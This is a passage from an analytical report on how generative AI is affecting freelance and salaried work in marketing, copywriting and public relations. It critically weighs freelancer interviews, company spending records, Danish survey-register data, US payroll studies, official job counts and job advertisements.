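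A woman who does search and social media marketing told Hasan that clients justify a lower offer by saying, "I can do this with AI, too." The threat was enough to lower her price, though the client may never have tried. This bargaining would not appear in the first-year study that found no change in average budgets, because it happens after the client has posted the job.

A former logo designer said his community had an informal rule against designing a logo for less than five dollars. By 2025, people were charging one to three dollars. He blamed inexperienced freelancers first, then AI and template services such as Canva. Only three of the thirty interviewees described price pressure directly, so the interviews show how it works but not how common it is. Hasan recruited participants through personal networks and Facebook groups, and 25 of them were students. A language model made a first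 pass at classifying their answers, and Hasan alone made the final decisions.

Clients also disagree about whether freelancers should use AI. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), a study of AI disclosure in freelance work, describes some clients who forbid it and others who make unrealistic demands because they expect so much from it. A freelancer who uses ChatGPT to save time may be breaking one client's rules, while another client may have already shortened the deadline on the assumption that freelancers use it.

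Several accounts describe a newer kind of job in which the client generates a draft with AI and pays someone to fix it. Rajpal (2026), in *From Producing to Validating*, reports that clients pay less for this than they used to pay for original work. The claim comes from an unfinished interview study, and Rajpal doesn't say how many people were interviewed. A graphic designer told Hasan that her clients send AI-generated ideas as the brief, and she then has to redo them.

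*AI-Driven Transformation of Platform Work* (Latif, 2026) surveyed 52 freelancers in Kenya and interviewed 20 of them. A web developer recalled that writing work dropped at first, and that clients who were unhappy with the quality of AI text then came back for someone to edit and correct it. Writers were the most worried group in the survey, averaging 2.4 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.0 for developers. However, the fieldwork ran from January to July 2024, and current models make fewer of the mistakes that brought those clients back.

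Whether a lower fee means lower hourly pay depends on how long the work takes. Suppose a writer used to earn $150 for an article that took five hours, or $30 an hour. A client now offers $60 to repair an AI draft. If the repair takes two hours, the writer still earns $30 an hour but needs two and a half times as many jobs to earn the same income. If the draft contains invented facts and the repair takes four hours, the pay drops to $15 an hour.

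Translators went through this before ChatGPT. As machine translation improved, agencies increasingly hired them to correct its output at a discount. Rajpal points out that repairing a fluent but wrong sentence can take more care than translating the original from scratch. He also predicts that freelancers who mostly fix drafts will lose practice at writing, and that better models will then take over the fixing too. Chin and colleagues found near-identical hourly rates, but their average combines repair jobs with chatbot building and video production and leaves out fixed-price jobs, so it doesn't contradict him.

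### Clients who do the work themselves

Some work never reaches a freelancer. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), a study of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, describes people using AI to write first drafts of material for clients and the public. They found that it mostly helped them get to a usable first version faster, and they still chose among the results and edited them. One participant liked the professional English but had to correct the text to make it "sound like me".

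OpenAI's usage records suggest that many people now try work outside their own occupation. In *Work at the Frontier*, Chin and Richmond (2026) found that 43.5% of the ChatGPT messages they could link to a particular occupation's tasks concerned an occupation other than the user's own. These messages made up only 16.8% of all work-related messages, because many requests don't belong to any one occupation. Marketing tasks were among those that spread to workers in many other occupations. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026), which puts the sample at more than 800,000 messages from US users, gives the example of a small-business owner who drafts copy without help.

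The messages can't show whether the owner used to pay someone for the copy. If so, the writing has moved to a person whose job title has nothing to do with writing, and Upwork has no record of the change because the owner never posted the job.

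## Company spending and adoption records

Upwork's records show which jobs clients stopped advertising, but not what those clients did instead. Company accounts provide some evidence of that, because they record payments to both freelancers and AI providers. In Denmark, researchers have also linked surveys about AI to official records of pay and hours. The two kinds of evidence seem to conflict. A group of US companies now spends a far smaller share of its money on freelance platforms, while Danish employees who use AI have had the same changes in hours and pay as those who don't.

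### Freelancers and AI in the same accounts

Ramp sells software that companies use to pay bills and manage company cards. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses payments made by Ramp's customers from late 2021 to the third quarter of 2025. Stevens is Ramp's director of applied science, and the company has an interest in its data looking useful.

The sample is limited to companies that were spending through Ramp in 2021 and paid a freelance platform in both of the first two quarters of 2022. The platforms include Upwork, Fiverr and MarketerHire, which supplies freelance marketers. The only AI providers counted are OpenAI and Anthropic, because Ramp's records don't clearly separate Google, Meta and Microsoft's AI products from their other products.

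Freelance platforms received 0.66% of these companies' spending in the last quarter of 2021 and 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025. Over the same period, the share going to the two AI providers rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the companies that paid a freelance platform in the second quarter of 2022 paid none in the same quarter of 2025.

Those totals don't show whether the companies that cut freelancers were the ones that bought AI. Stevens therefore divided the companies into four groups by exposure, meaning the share of their spending that went to freelance platforms in the second quarter of 2022, and compared the groups using difference-in-differences. If AI replaces freelance work, the most exposed companies should cut back on freelancers most and buy the most AI, and he found that they did. By the third quarter of 2025, the share of spending that went to freelance platforms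 had fallen by 15 percentage points more in the most exposed group than in the least exposed one, and the share spent on AI had risen by 0.8 points more. The most exposed companies also started buying AI earlier.

The paper's best-known result is the ratio of the two changes. For every dollar less they spent on freelancers, companies in the most exposed group spent about three cents more on AI. Companies in the next most exposed group spent 30 cents more, though that result was statistically significant only in the final quarter.

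### Why three cents is not the price of replacing a freelancer

The spending records do not establish that AI now does the same work for a thirtieth of the price. The reported ratios are also inconsistent. Ramp's *AI's first substitution*, a blog post about the paper, describes cost savings of roughly 25 times, but three cents on the dollar would be 33 times, and the rounded changes of 0.8 and 15 points give about five cents, or 19 times.

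A bigger problem is that AI spending rose by similar amounts in the two groups, so the tenfold gap between three cents and 30 cents comes mostly from how much freelance spending fell in each. In the second group, platform spending fell by only 2 points, so a ratio of 30 cents implies that AI spending rose by about 0.6 points, close to the 0.8 points in the most exposed group. If there were a going rate for replacing a freelancer with AI, the ratios should have been much closer.

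Across the whole sample, however, the platforms' share of total spending fell by 0.52 points while AI providers' share rose by 2.85 points, about five and a half times as much. Most of the AI money must have gone to uses other than replacing freelancers from these platforms, such as help with programming or AI features in a company's own products. The three-cent figure leaves out most of that money because it includes only how much more the most exposed companies spent on AI than the least exposed.

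The payments also don't show what kind of work companies were paying for. An invoice from OpenAI looks the same whether the customer generated product descriptions or debugged its website. Several of the platforms specialise in programmers or consultants, and Stevens reports no separate results for writing, design or marketing.

The ratio also leaves out the cost of the staff who now do the work with AI. Consider a hypothetical company that used to buy $1,000 worth of articles a month. It now pays $30 for AI, and its marketing manager spends eight hours a month prompting and editing at $50 an hour. The company's payments show a saving of 97%, but the saving falls to 57% when the manager's time is included. Stevens acknowledges that he can't see in-house costs such as computing infrastructure and extra engineers.

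### Other reasons the spending could have fallen

Every company in the sample was already a customer of freelance platforms in early 2022, so the sample excludes companies that started using them later, such as one that hired its first Upwork designer in 2023. Many businesses use freelancers for a while and then stop, so some of the 50% that had stopped by 2025 would have done so even without generative AI. It would help to compare that figure with the share of 2018 users that had stopped by 2021, but Stevens's data don't go back that far.

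The most exposed group may also include companies whose freelance spending was only temporarily high. A company that redesigned its website in spring 2022 would have paid freelancers an unusually large share of its spending that quarter, then a smaller share once the website was finished. Requiring payments in two consecutive quarters reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. Stevens also found that the most exposed companies had spent significantly more on platforms in late 2021 than in early 2022, so their share was already falling before ChatGPT. He points out that the later drop was much larger and lasted.

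The companies also changed over these four years. A start-up with eight employees may buy all its design work on Fiverr, but by the time it has eighty, it probably employs a designer. Other companies may have kept the same freelancers but begun paying them directly, which avoids the platform's fee. In both cases the platform loses a customer without AI taking over any work. Total payments to platforms began to shrink only by the third quarter of 2024, so for part of the period their share of spending fell because other spending was growing faster.

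The paper also misdates ChatGPT's release to October 2022 instead of 30 November, and it treats the third quarter of 2022 as the first affected by AI, though ChatGPT did not yet exist. This hardly matters for results from 2025, but it makes the paper's split between the periods before and after AI less clean than it looks.

Some of the evidence favours AI as a cause. Ordinary customer turnover should have reduced payments to platforms from 2022 onwards, but the lasting decline in dollars spent came roughly two years later, after the models had improved considerably. Start-ups that outgrow freelancers also have no obvious reason to buy more AI than other companies, although small technology companies may be keen on both freelancers and AI. Together with the platform studies, the payments make it likely that AI replaced some of this freelance work. They can't show how much it replaced, and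 they don't support the prediction in Ramp's post that AI will create more roles than it destroys.

### Companies that buy AI and the people they employ

A second paper from Ramp, *A New Look at AI’s Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026), covers employees instead of freelancers. It matches payments at 21,559 US companies with monthly workforce records from January 2021 to February 2026. Revelio Labs reconstructed the workforce records from online professional profiles.

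A company counted as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row, and 5,633 companies did so. The researchers ranked these companies by AI spending per employee in those first three months, calling the top third heavy adopters and the rest light adopters.

Kharazian and colleagues compared each adopter with companies that hadn't yet adopted AI but would later do so at a similar intensity. Companies that never bought AI would make a poor comparison because adopters were already growing faster. Median growth in the year before adoption was 6% for adopters, compared with 1.6% for companies that never bought AI. The changes in the table are averages over the first two years after adoption.

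| | Light adopters | Heavy adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly AI spending per employee | $2.78 | $33.67 |
| Average number of employees before adoption | 193 | 27 |
| Change in all employees | −0.6% (not significant) | +10.2% |
| Change in entry-level employees | −1.7% (not significant) | +12.0% |
| Change in marketing employees | +1.4% (not significant) | +5.7% (borderline) |
| Change in entry-level share of workforce | −0.5 points | +1.1 points |
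| Change in marketing share of workforce | +0.3 points (not significant) | −0.4 points (not significant) |

Heavy adopters of AI grew and hired more junior people. Kharazian and colleagues conclude that readers should be sceptical when chief executives blame layoffs on AI, and advise young people choosing between similar employers to pick the one that uses AI.

That conclusion goes further than the design allows, because companies don't adopt AI at random moments. A start-up that has just raised money may buy AI tools and spend the next year hiring, and the funding would be the cause of both. A third of the adopters had venture capital backing, compared with about a tenth of the other companies. Similar growth before adoption can't rule this out, because the funding arrives at about the same time as the tools. The estimated gap in headcount also widens from 2% after three months to about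 32% after eighteen, which seems implausibly large for an effect of spending that began at $34 a month per employee.

The marketing figure is weaker evidence still. In three of the eleven months tested before adoption, marketing headcount at heavy adopters already differed significantly from that of the comparison group. The method could also explain why marketing appeared to grow only about half as fast as the whole company, a gap that might otherwise suggest AI was doing some of the marketing. Many small companies have no marketers, so the researchers added one to every marketing count before taking logarithms. For a company with one marketer, this makes a 10% rise look like roughly 5%. They didn't add one to total headcount, so the two figures aren't comparable.

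The paper has no category for writers, designers or other creative staff, and no figure for junior marketers. Its "entry-level" group made up 42% of adopters' employees before adoption, so it includes many people who are well past their first job. Light adopters are more than twice as numerous and much closer in size to an ordinary employer, and their entry-level share fell slightly but significantly.

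Heavy adopters' headcount growth was statistically significant only in the information industry, which includes software, internet and media companies. Advertising and public relations agencies belong to professional and technical services, where heavy adopters' headcount rose by an estimated 7%, an increase that could be due to chance. So the paper offers no sign that buying AI leads companies to cut marketing staff, and very little evidence that it leads them to hire more.

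### What Danish marketers and journalists reported

Payment records also leave out every employee who uses a free chatbot. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, instead surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2024. The workers were in 11 occupations that AI could plausibly affect, including marketing and journalism. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the answers to official monthly records of each person's earnings, hours and occupation, up to December 2024.

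About 22% of the people Humlum and Vestergaard invited ended up in the linked sample, which is not much better than some trade surveys. But the researchers could check for bias in ways a trade body can't. They drew names from national registers, so they knew the age and earnings of people who didn't reply. They also randomly varied the prize for taking part, from 1,000 to 10,000 kroner. Larger prizes brought in somewhat more people, but the share who used AI at work differed by no more than about two percentage points between prize groups.

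Across the 11 occupations, 64% of workers had used a chatbot for work, 35% used one weekly and 16% used one daily. Marketing professionals and software developers reported the highest use. In the typical marketing professional's workplace, an estimated 84% of colleagues said their employer encouraged chatbot use, compared with 45% in the typical journalist's.

The next table shows what users said they gained.

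| Among people who had used a chatbot for work | Marketing | Journalism | All 11 occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved any time | 89.8% | 67.0% | 75.6% |
| Saved more than an hour on days they used it | 33.4% | 10.7% | 15.9% |
| Did better work | 69.8% | 39.4% | 53.2% |
| Were more creative | 62.5% | 46.7% | 48.2% |
| Time saved as a share of all working hours | 6.1% | 2.5% | 3.0% |

The last row combines how often people used chatbots with how much time they saved on those days. Someone who saves 90 minutes one day a week, for example, saves 3.75% of a 40-hour week. Marketing had the largest savings of the 11 occupations, at nearly two and a half hours a week. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), put the savings at 6.8% of work time for marketing professionals whose employers encouraged AI.

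These savings are much smaller than the 40% that Noy and Zhang measured on short writing tasks, and about half the 13% in the earlier example of a ten-person press office. The main reason is that people use chatbots for only part of their work. Across all 11 occupations, the typical user used one every third or fourth day, according to the 2025 version, and spent 5% to 6% of that day's working hours on it. Many also lacked the training and support that participants in an experiment get. The savings are also the workers' own estimates, which Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge may be too high.

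### New tasks, and old tasks with a new tool

Most marketing professionals who saved time didn't plan to rest. When the survey asked what they expected to do if AI saved time on a task, 86% chose spending more time on other tasks and 34% chose doing more of the same one. Fewer than one in ten chose longer breaks or more leisure. (People could choose several answers, and these are expectations, not records of what they did.)

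Some users also said that AI had given them new kinds of work. Across the 11 occupations, about 8% of users said this where the employer had taken no initiative on AI, and roughly 17% where it had. Humlum and Vestergaard sorted workers' written descriptions of these tasks. About 42% of the AI-related tasks involved producing something with AI, such as drafts, ideas or data summaries. Another 35% involved checking AI's output or making sure its use was legal and ethical, and about 26% involved fitting AI into how the workplace operates.

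Marketing professionals described prompting a chatbot for slogans, product descriptions and social media posts, reviewing the results for quality and fit with the brand, and analysing campaign data. Journalists described checking facts in AI-generated text. Reviewing AI copy is a new task, but getting a chatbot to write a product description is mostly an old task done with a new tool. A worker who calls it new may be describing the change that took the task away from a copywriter. The largest of the three categories is therefore weak evidence that AI creates work. The checking and integration tasks are better evidence, though some of the integration work will end once the systems are in place.

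AI also created new work for some people who had never used a chatbot. About 4% of them said it had increased their workload. Teachers were the clearest case because they had to deal with AI-written homework.

### No measurable effect on pay or hours

Chatbot users earned more than non-users, by about 9% with employer encouragement and about 4% without it, after adjusting for occupation, age, gender and experience. But the whole gap existed before ChatGPT. Humlum and Vestergaard compared how the two groups' earnings and hours had changed since November 2022 and found average effects close to zero, ruling out any larger than 2%.

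The result was the same for daily users, people who had started in the first year and people who reported saving more than an hour a day. It was also the same for marketing professionals, even though their pay could easily have changed because most of those under collective agreements negotiate wages at company level. Users' own accounts mostly matched the records, with 97.7% saying that chatbots hadn't affected their earnings.

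The small time savings make this result less surprising. Users saved 3% of their hours on average, so their paid hours would have fallen by only about 3% even if every saved hour had been cut from the payroll. The study rules out changes above 2%, which excludes that extreme case but not one in which half the saved time was cut. Its estimates for marketing alone are much less precise. In the 2025 version, which used data to June 2024, estimates for single occupations generally ruled out only changes above 6%, about as much as the total time marketing professionals said they saved.

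Comparing individuals can also miss people who have already lost their jobs. Humlum and Vestergaard sampled people who were working in the 11 occupations in June 2024, so their sample excludes, for example, a marketing assistant who lost her job in 2023 and never found another in the field.

Users did move into new occupations more often than non-users by December 2024, and the earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. The pattern was strongest in IT support, followed by office work. This may be because AI helps people enter a new occupation, or because people who have just changed jobs find a chatbot more useful.

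### Young staff at workplaces that encouraged AI

To find out whether employers cut jobs, Humlum and Vestergaard compared workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with those that didn't. The records cover everyone at each workplace, including people who had since left, so the comparison largely avoids the bias that would come from omitting them. Total employment changed similarly in the two groups, to within 2%. Hiring, departures and the hours of long-standing staff also changed similarly.

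Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell in several of the occupations, including marketing and journalism, much as a US payroll study had found, but it didn't fall faster at workplaces that encouraged AI use. Young workers' share of employment started at about 8% and fell by about 0.6 percentage points overall. The estimates rule out a difference of more than a third of a point in that share between workplaces that encouraged AI use and those that didn't. Since 43% of workers were at workplaces that encouraged it, Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that AI could account for at most 0.14 points of the fall, or about a quarter.

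That ceiling is probably too low, because it assumes that AI had no effect at the other workplaces. About 40% of workers had used a chatbot even where their employer did nothing to promote it, and encouragement raised use by about 36 percentage points. If AI reduces young workers' share in proportion to how many people use it, a difference of up to a third of a point between workplaces with and without encouragement could mean a difference of up to 0.9 points between a workplace where everybody uses AI and one where nobody does. At the actual rate of 64%, AI could have accounted for nearly 0.6 points, which is the whole fall.

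This is an upper limit, and the best estimate is still close to zero. The Danish records show no sign that companies that adopted AI replaced young staff with it, but they can't rule it out as firmly as the 0.14 implies.

### How freelancers can lose work while employees keep theirs

The US companies' spending on freelance platforms and the Danish employees' unchanged hours would be consistent even within one country, because a company can use the time AI saves its staff to do work it used to hire freelancers for.

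In a hypothetical department, ten marketers each save 6.1% of a 40-hour week, or about 24 hours in total. If an article used to take a freelancer four hours, and a marketer with AI needs two, the department can use the saved time to write twelve articles a week that it used to order. Freelancers then lose 48 hours of paid work a week. This task displacement affects people outside the company, so the tax records still show ten people on full-time hours and the same salaries. When surveyed about AI, the marketers say that it has given them other things to do.

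The Danish answers about saved time fit this account, as does the guess by Teutloff and colleagues that clients' junior staff had taken over cheap freelance jobs. Nobody has yet traced this in a single set of records. Ramp could come close, since it has both freelance payments and workforce data for many of the same customers, but neither of its papers combines them.

A US company that spent $10 million a year through Ramp would have paid freelance platforms about $66,000 at the 2021 share and $14,000 at the 2025 share. Its freelancers would have lost nearly four-fifths of their income from that client. The $52,000 difference is less than the cost of employing one experienced marketer, so if the company had added or cut staff by that amount, the change would be too small to distinguish from ordinary changes in employment.

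Timing may also matter, since companies can cut outside spending more easily than staff. The Danish records stop two years after ChatGPT's release and cover chatbots, not the agents that companies began to buy in 2025, so they would not show a delayed effect on employees.

### What a comparison of adopters with non-adopters misses

As with the difference-in-differences method described earlier, the Danish comparisons have a weakness because AI may have affected the comparison group too. They would then miss that effect, which economists call the "missing intercept".

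In communications and marketing, the missing part could be large because companies hire other companies to do so much of the work. Suppose a furniture chain starts writing its own advertisements with ChatGPT and drops its advertising agency, which then lets two copywriters go. The chain has adopted AI and kept all its staff. If the agency doesn't encourage its own staff to use chatbots, the comparison counts it as a non-adopter that shrank, which makes AI adoption look good for employment. If it does, the comparison counts the two lost jobs among adopters, even though those losses have nothing to do with the agency's own use of AI.

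Humlum and Vestergaard check for spillovers in several ways. The 11 occupations kept a steady share of about 20% of all hours worked in Denmark, and almost no non-users said AI had affected their earnings. They also built an economic model in which adopters can harm other companies only if the adopters' own pay or employment changes. Neither changed, so the model implies that spillovers were small.

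The checks work better for the economy as a whole than for marketing. Only about 22,000 of the people in the 11 occupations, which also include teachers and office clerks, were marketing professionals, so a sizeable fall among them would barely change the 20%. The model assumes that companies produce everything with their own employees, which leaves out agencies and freelancers, the suppliers through whom the harm would spread in the furniture example. Self-employed copywriters appear in neither the survey nor the register.

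Employers' expectations can cause a similar error. An employer that has bought no AI may still leave a junior post empty because it expects to need fewer writers next year. It would count as a non-adopter, and the unfilled post would make adopters look better by comparison. Humlum and Vestergaard name such hiring freezes, along with the state of the economy, as possible reasons why young people's employment fell at both adopting and non-adopting workplaces.

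## Payrolls, official job counts and job advertisements

The Danish comparison of workplaces could not detect a hiring freeze that spread to employers without AI. A comparison of occupations can, because an unfilled junior marketing post counts as a loss to marketing whether or not the employer had bought AI. Payroll records and official job counts both allow that comparison. But payroll records and many official counts leave out freelancers, so they miss much of the writing work that companies stopped outsourcing.

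### Young workers in exposed occupations

ADP, the largest US payroll company, handles pay for firms with more than 26 million employees. In the August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed the full-time employees of companies that appeared in ADP's records every month from January 2021 to June 2026. This gave them a sample of 3.5 to 5 million people a month. They divided occupations into fifths by a published index of exposure to language models.

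| Employees | Change in number, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All ages, all occupations | about +6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth of occupations | about +4% |
| Aged 35 to 49, two most exposed fifths | about +10% |
| Aged 22 to 25, all occupations | −2% |
| Aged 22 to 25, two most exposed fifths | about −11% |
| Aged 22 to 25, three least exposed fifths | about +10% |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job loss from AI, since employment grew even in the most exposed occupations. Early-career workers were the exception. For every 100 employed in November 2022, there were 89 by June 2026 in the more exposed occupations and 110 in the less exposed ones. Early-career employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones, compared with 15% lower in July 2025. Only about half of the gap is a fall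 in employment, and the rest is growth in the less exposed occupations.

The gap opened because companies hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. Departure rates fell after 2022, and for young workers they fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. This pattern fits the earlier expectation that employers would find it easier to leave a post empty than to dismiss someone. It may not hold everywhere, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of California unemployment claims that found some signs of more layoffs among exposed graduates.

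The size of the youngest age group is unusually sensitive to hiring because its members keep aging out of it. In a hypothetical company with 100 employees aged 22 to 25, about 25 turn 26 every year. If another 20 leave the company each year, it has to hire 45 young people a year to keep the group at 100. A 20% cut in hiring would shrink the group by 9% within a year without any dismissals. The group aged 26 to 30 would shrink less, because 25 people would still age into it.

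Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records of conversations with its chatbot Claude to separate automated from augmentative use. Young workers' employment grew about 10 percentage points less for each standard deviation increase in an occupation's automated use. Augmentative use had no clear association with their employment growth, but was associated with slightly faster growth for workers aged 41 to 49. The researchers call this age pattern their most direct evidence about the mechanism.

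Chatbot records are still fairly indirect evidence of task displacement, because they show how someone talks to a chatbot and not what an employer does as a result. Anthropic's own example of augmentative use is a person who drafts a marketing strategy with Claude and then asks for more concrete metrics. If that person is a director who would once have had a human assistant write the first draft, the use augments the director's work but also displaces the assistant's task.

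### Where marketers and press officers appear

Public relations specialists, market research analysts and marketing specialists are in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Marketing managers, advertising managers, graphic designers and art directors are in the next fifth. Writers and editors aren't among the 50 largest occupations in any of the five groups, which reflects how few are full-time employees of companies like these.

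An occupation's level of exposure to AI does not by itself show whether it employed more or fewer young people. Young people's employment rose in about 30% of the most exposed occupations, compared with 60% of the least exposed. Public relations could be among that 30%.

In communications and marketing, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) give results by age only for marketing managers, whom they group with sales managers. Their November 2025 version reported that employment of young marketing and sales managers had followed a similar decline to that of young software developers and customer service workers, but a smaller one. Employment of young software developers had fallen nearly 20% from its late-2022 peak. The 2026 revision extends the chart for marketing and sales managers to June 2026, without giving percentages.

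Sales managers probably make up most of this combined group. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) reports 637,080 sales managers and 395,240 marketing managers in May 2025. In the more recent Claude records, marketing managers are among the occupations with the most augmentative use, and sales managers are among those with the most automated use. If automated use is what reduces junior employment, most of the decline should have been in sales.

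Marketing managers aged 22 to 25 are also unusual, since most people of that age in a marketing department are assistants, coordinators or specialists. A separate series for marketing specialists would be much more informative, but the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's public dashboard doesn't include one. It charts only software developers, customer service representatives, stock clerks and home health aides.

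The payroll records are probably large enough for such a series. They include roughly 300,000 workers aged 22 to 25 in a typical month. If about 0.2% of them are public relations specialists, as in the whole workforce, the records would include some 600, enough to detect a fall of a fifth. The government's monthly household survey would include only a handful of specialists that age.

### How much weight the 19% can bear

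Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as descriptive facts, not as estimates of what AI caused. For communications and marketing, the most relevant caution is that the estimates shrink when education is taken into account. In the main regression, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Controlling for each occupation's share of graduates halved the difference to 9 points, which was only borderline significant. In the larger sample of companies that starts in 2021, the same control reduced the difference from 19 points to 6, which was not statistically significant.

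In the fifth of occupations least exposed to AI, none has a workforce with more than 35% graduates, so the headline comparison is between marketing specialists and cleaners, warehouse workers and home health aides. Among occupations where at least 70% of workers have degrees, young people's employment fell overall, and the differences between more and less exposed occupations were much smaller.

Controlling for education may remove part of AI's real effect, since language models are good at the written knowledge that colleges teach. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the two estimates as a range. The lower end seems the safer guide for this field, because a public relations specialist typically needs a bachelor's degree, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and the natural comparison for a young press officer is another recent graduate.

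A stricter method compares occupations within the same company and month, which removes the effect of company-wide shocks such as a collapse in sales. By this measure, employment of young workers fell by about 7% in the most exposed fifth of occupations and 11% in the next, relative to the least exposed. These estimates are also fragile. Applying the sample rules from the first version of the study to the improved data reduced the estimate for the most exposed fifth from about 11% to 5%, and it was no longer statistically significant. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the research, acknowledges that this raises legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI caused.

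The size of the fall also depends on how the researchers handle missing job titles. ADP has no title for about 30% of workers. With the gaps left unfilled, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth fell by 8%. When the researchers filled them using each worker's earlier or later job title, the fall was 12%. They say that the choice doesn't drive their findings. That is true of the direction, but filling the gaps makes the estimated fall 1.5 times as large.

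### What a national survey shows

The ADP sample has a larger share of large firms than the US economy and very few firms with under ten employees, so it largely misses small agencies. It also includes only companies that survived the whole period, and their employment grew about twice as fast as US employment overall. If young marketers moved from large companies to small ones, the data would show only that they had left the large companies.

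Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked their results against the American Community Survey, a large government survey with data to 2024. In ADP's payroll records, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024. The survey showed a relative fall of only 2 points, which could be due to chance. The survey's population weights changed in 2024, which may explain some of the discrepancy. Without weights, the survey's gap roughly doubles but is still far smaller than the gap in the payroll records.

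The overall figures hide large differences between sectors. The table covers workers aged 22 to 25 from 2022 to 2024. The "gap" is the change in the most exposed fifth minus the change in the least exposed fifth.

| Sector | Most exposed jobs, survey | Most exposed jobs, ADP | Gap, survey (points) | Gap, ADP (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and finance | −8% | −6% | −21 | −23 |
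| Goods-producing | +2% | +8% | +6 | −4 |
| Trade, transport and utilities | −6% | +4% | −5 | −11 |
| Education, health and public administration | +13% | +7% | +25 | −7 |
| Leisure and other services | +6% | +5% | −2 | −8 |

Advertising and public relations agencies belong to professional services, where both sources show exposed young workers losing ground by similar amounts. But a quarter of public relations specialists work in education or government, where the two sources give different estimates of the gap and both show more young people in exposed jobs than in 2022. Graduates seeking public relations work may therefore have found universities and councils still hiring while agencies were not, but this is a guess because the figures cover all exposed occupations.

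Findings from other data sets are more consistent about the direction of employment changes than about their cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that a Census Bureau working paper by Tucker found a similar pattern by age and industry in government records, and that Klein Teeselink used LinkedIn profiles to find declines in AI-exposed entry-level employment in the United Kingdom. In Denmark, employment of young marketing workers fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged AI use than at those that did not.

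### Official counts of marketers and public relations specialists

Anyone using official counts to check whether the field is shrinking can easily compare figures that cover different groups of workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes one set of figures for employees only and another that includes the self-employed.

| Occupation | Employees only | Including self-employed |
|---|---|---|
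| Public relations specialists | 275,550 (May 2023) | 314,500 (2025) |
| Market research analysts and marketing specialists | 899,580 (May 2025) | 941,700 (2024) |
| Marketing managers | 395,240 (May 2025) | 407,000 (2024) |
| Advertising and promotions managers | 21,470 (May 2025) | 27,000 (2024) |

Two figures for public relations specialists appear on different pages of the bureau's website, and the later one is 14% higher than the one from two years before. The difference in definition could account for the whole gap, so it does not show that the occupation grew. For advertising and promotions managers, the wider count is 26% higher than the narrower one, even though it is from a year earlier.

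The employees-only survey is also slow to show change. Its May 2025 figures combine six rounds of questionnaires, the oldest from November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release. If every employer had cut its public relations staff by 12% in the summer of 2024, only the two latest rounds would reflect the cut, and the published count would fall by roughly 4%.

Federal Reserve Economic Data's *Employed full time* (2026) lists how many full-time employees described themselves as public relations specialists each year. The figures come from a household survey and use a consistent definition.

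| Year | Full-time public relations specialists | Change on previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 113,000 | |
| 2022 | 105,000 | −7% |
| 2023 | 126,000 | +20% |
| 2024 | 96,000 | −24% |
| 2025 | 106,000 | +10% |

The fall in 2024 is probably mostly noise, although it is large and comes at a plausible time for AI to have had an effect. The figures come from the survey's earnings questions, which go to 10,000 to 12,000 workers a month. By a rough calculation, about 90 full-time public relations specialists answer them in a year, which gives each annual figure a margin of error of around 20%. The count rose by 1% from 2022 to 2025, but the true change could be a substantial fall or a substantial rise. These totals are also far below the employer counts, presumably because many people whom employers class as public relations specialists describe their jobs differently.

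Pay shows no sign of a collapse in demand. The median annual wage of a public relations specialist rose 12% before inflation, from $66,750 in May 2023 to $74,750 in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. But the median also depends on the mix of workers. An occupation that hires fewer juniors loses some of its lowest salaries, so its median rises even if nobody gets a raise. The payroll study avoids this problem by looking at new hires separately, and it found no obvious relationship between AI exposure and young recruits' starting pay.

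None of these official figures could confirm or refute the payroll result for this field. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of the dashboard's sample in November 2022. If public relations has the same share, and if employment of its young workers is 19% lower than it would otherwise be, total employment in the occupation is about 1.4%, or 4,400 jobs, lower. The margin of error on the bureau's May 2023 count was about 3%. A serious loss of opportunities for new graduates can therefore go undetected in the total, although 4,400 jobs is more than three-quarters of the growth the bureau projects for the occupation over ten years.

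### What job advertisements add and miss

Job advertisements should change before employment does, since a company has to decide to recruit before anyone joins. They also list job titles and required experience, so researchers can separate a junior copywriter's job from a head of content's. Advertisements proved very useful for studying freelance work, where posting a job is close to ordering the work, but they are harder to interpret for permanent jobs.

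An employer may advertise one vacancy on four websites, or use one advertisement to recruit four people. It may also promote someone internally without advertising, or leave an advertisement up with no urgent plan to hire. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research by Wiles and Horton suggesting that AI leads employers to post more jobs that they have less intention of filling, because advertisements now take almost no effort to write.

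Suppose a company used to advertise ten marketing jobs a year and fill eight. It now drafts its advertisements with ChatGPT, advertises twelve jobs and fills seven. A researcher who saw only the advertisements would conclude that hiring had risen, when it had fallen.

The choice between advertisements and payroll records can change a study's conclusion. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements to study why the share of junior people among new hires had fallen. They compared AI and remote work as possible causes, since remote work may make it harder to train beginners. In their data, the link with AI did not hold once they took remote work into account. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran nearly the same analysis on ADP's payroll records, the link with AI became stronger and the link with remote work mostly disappeared.

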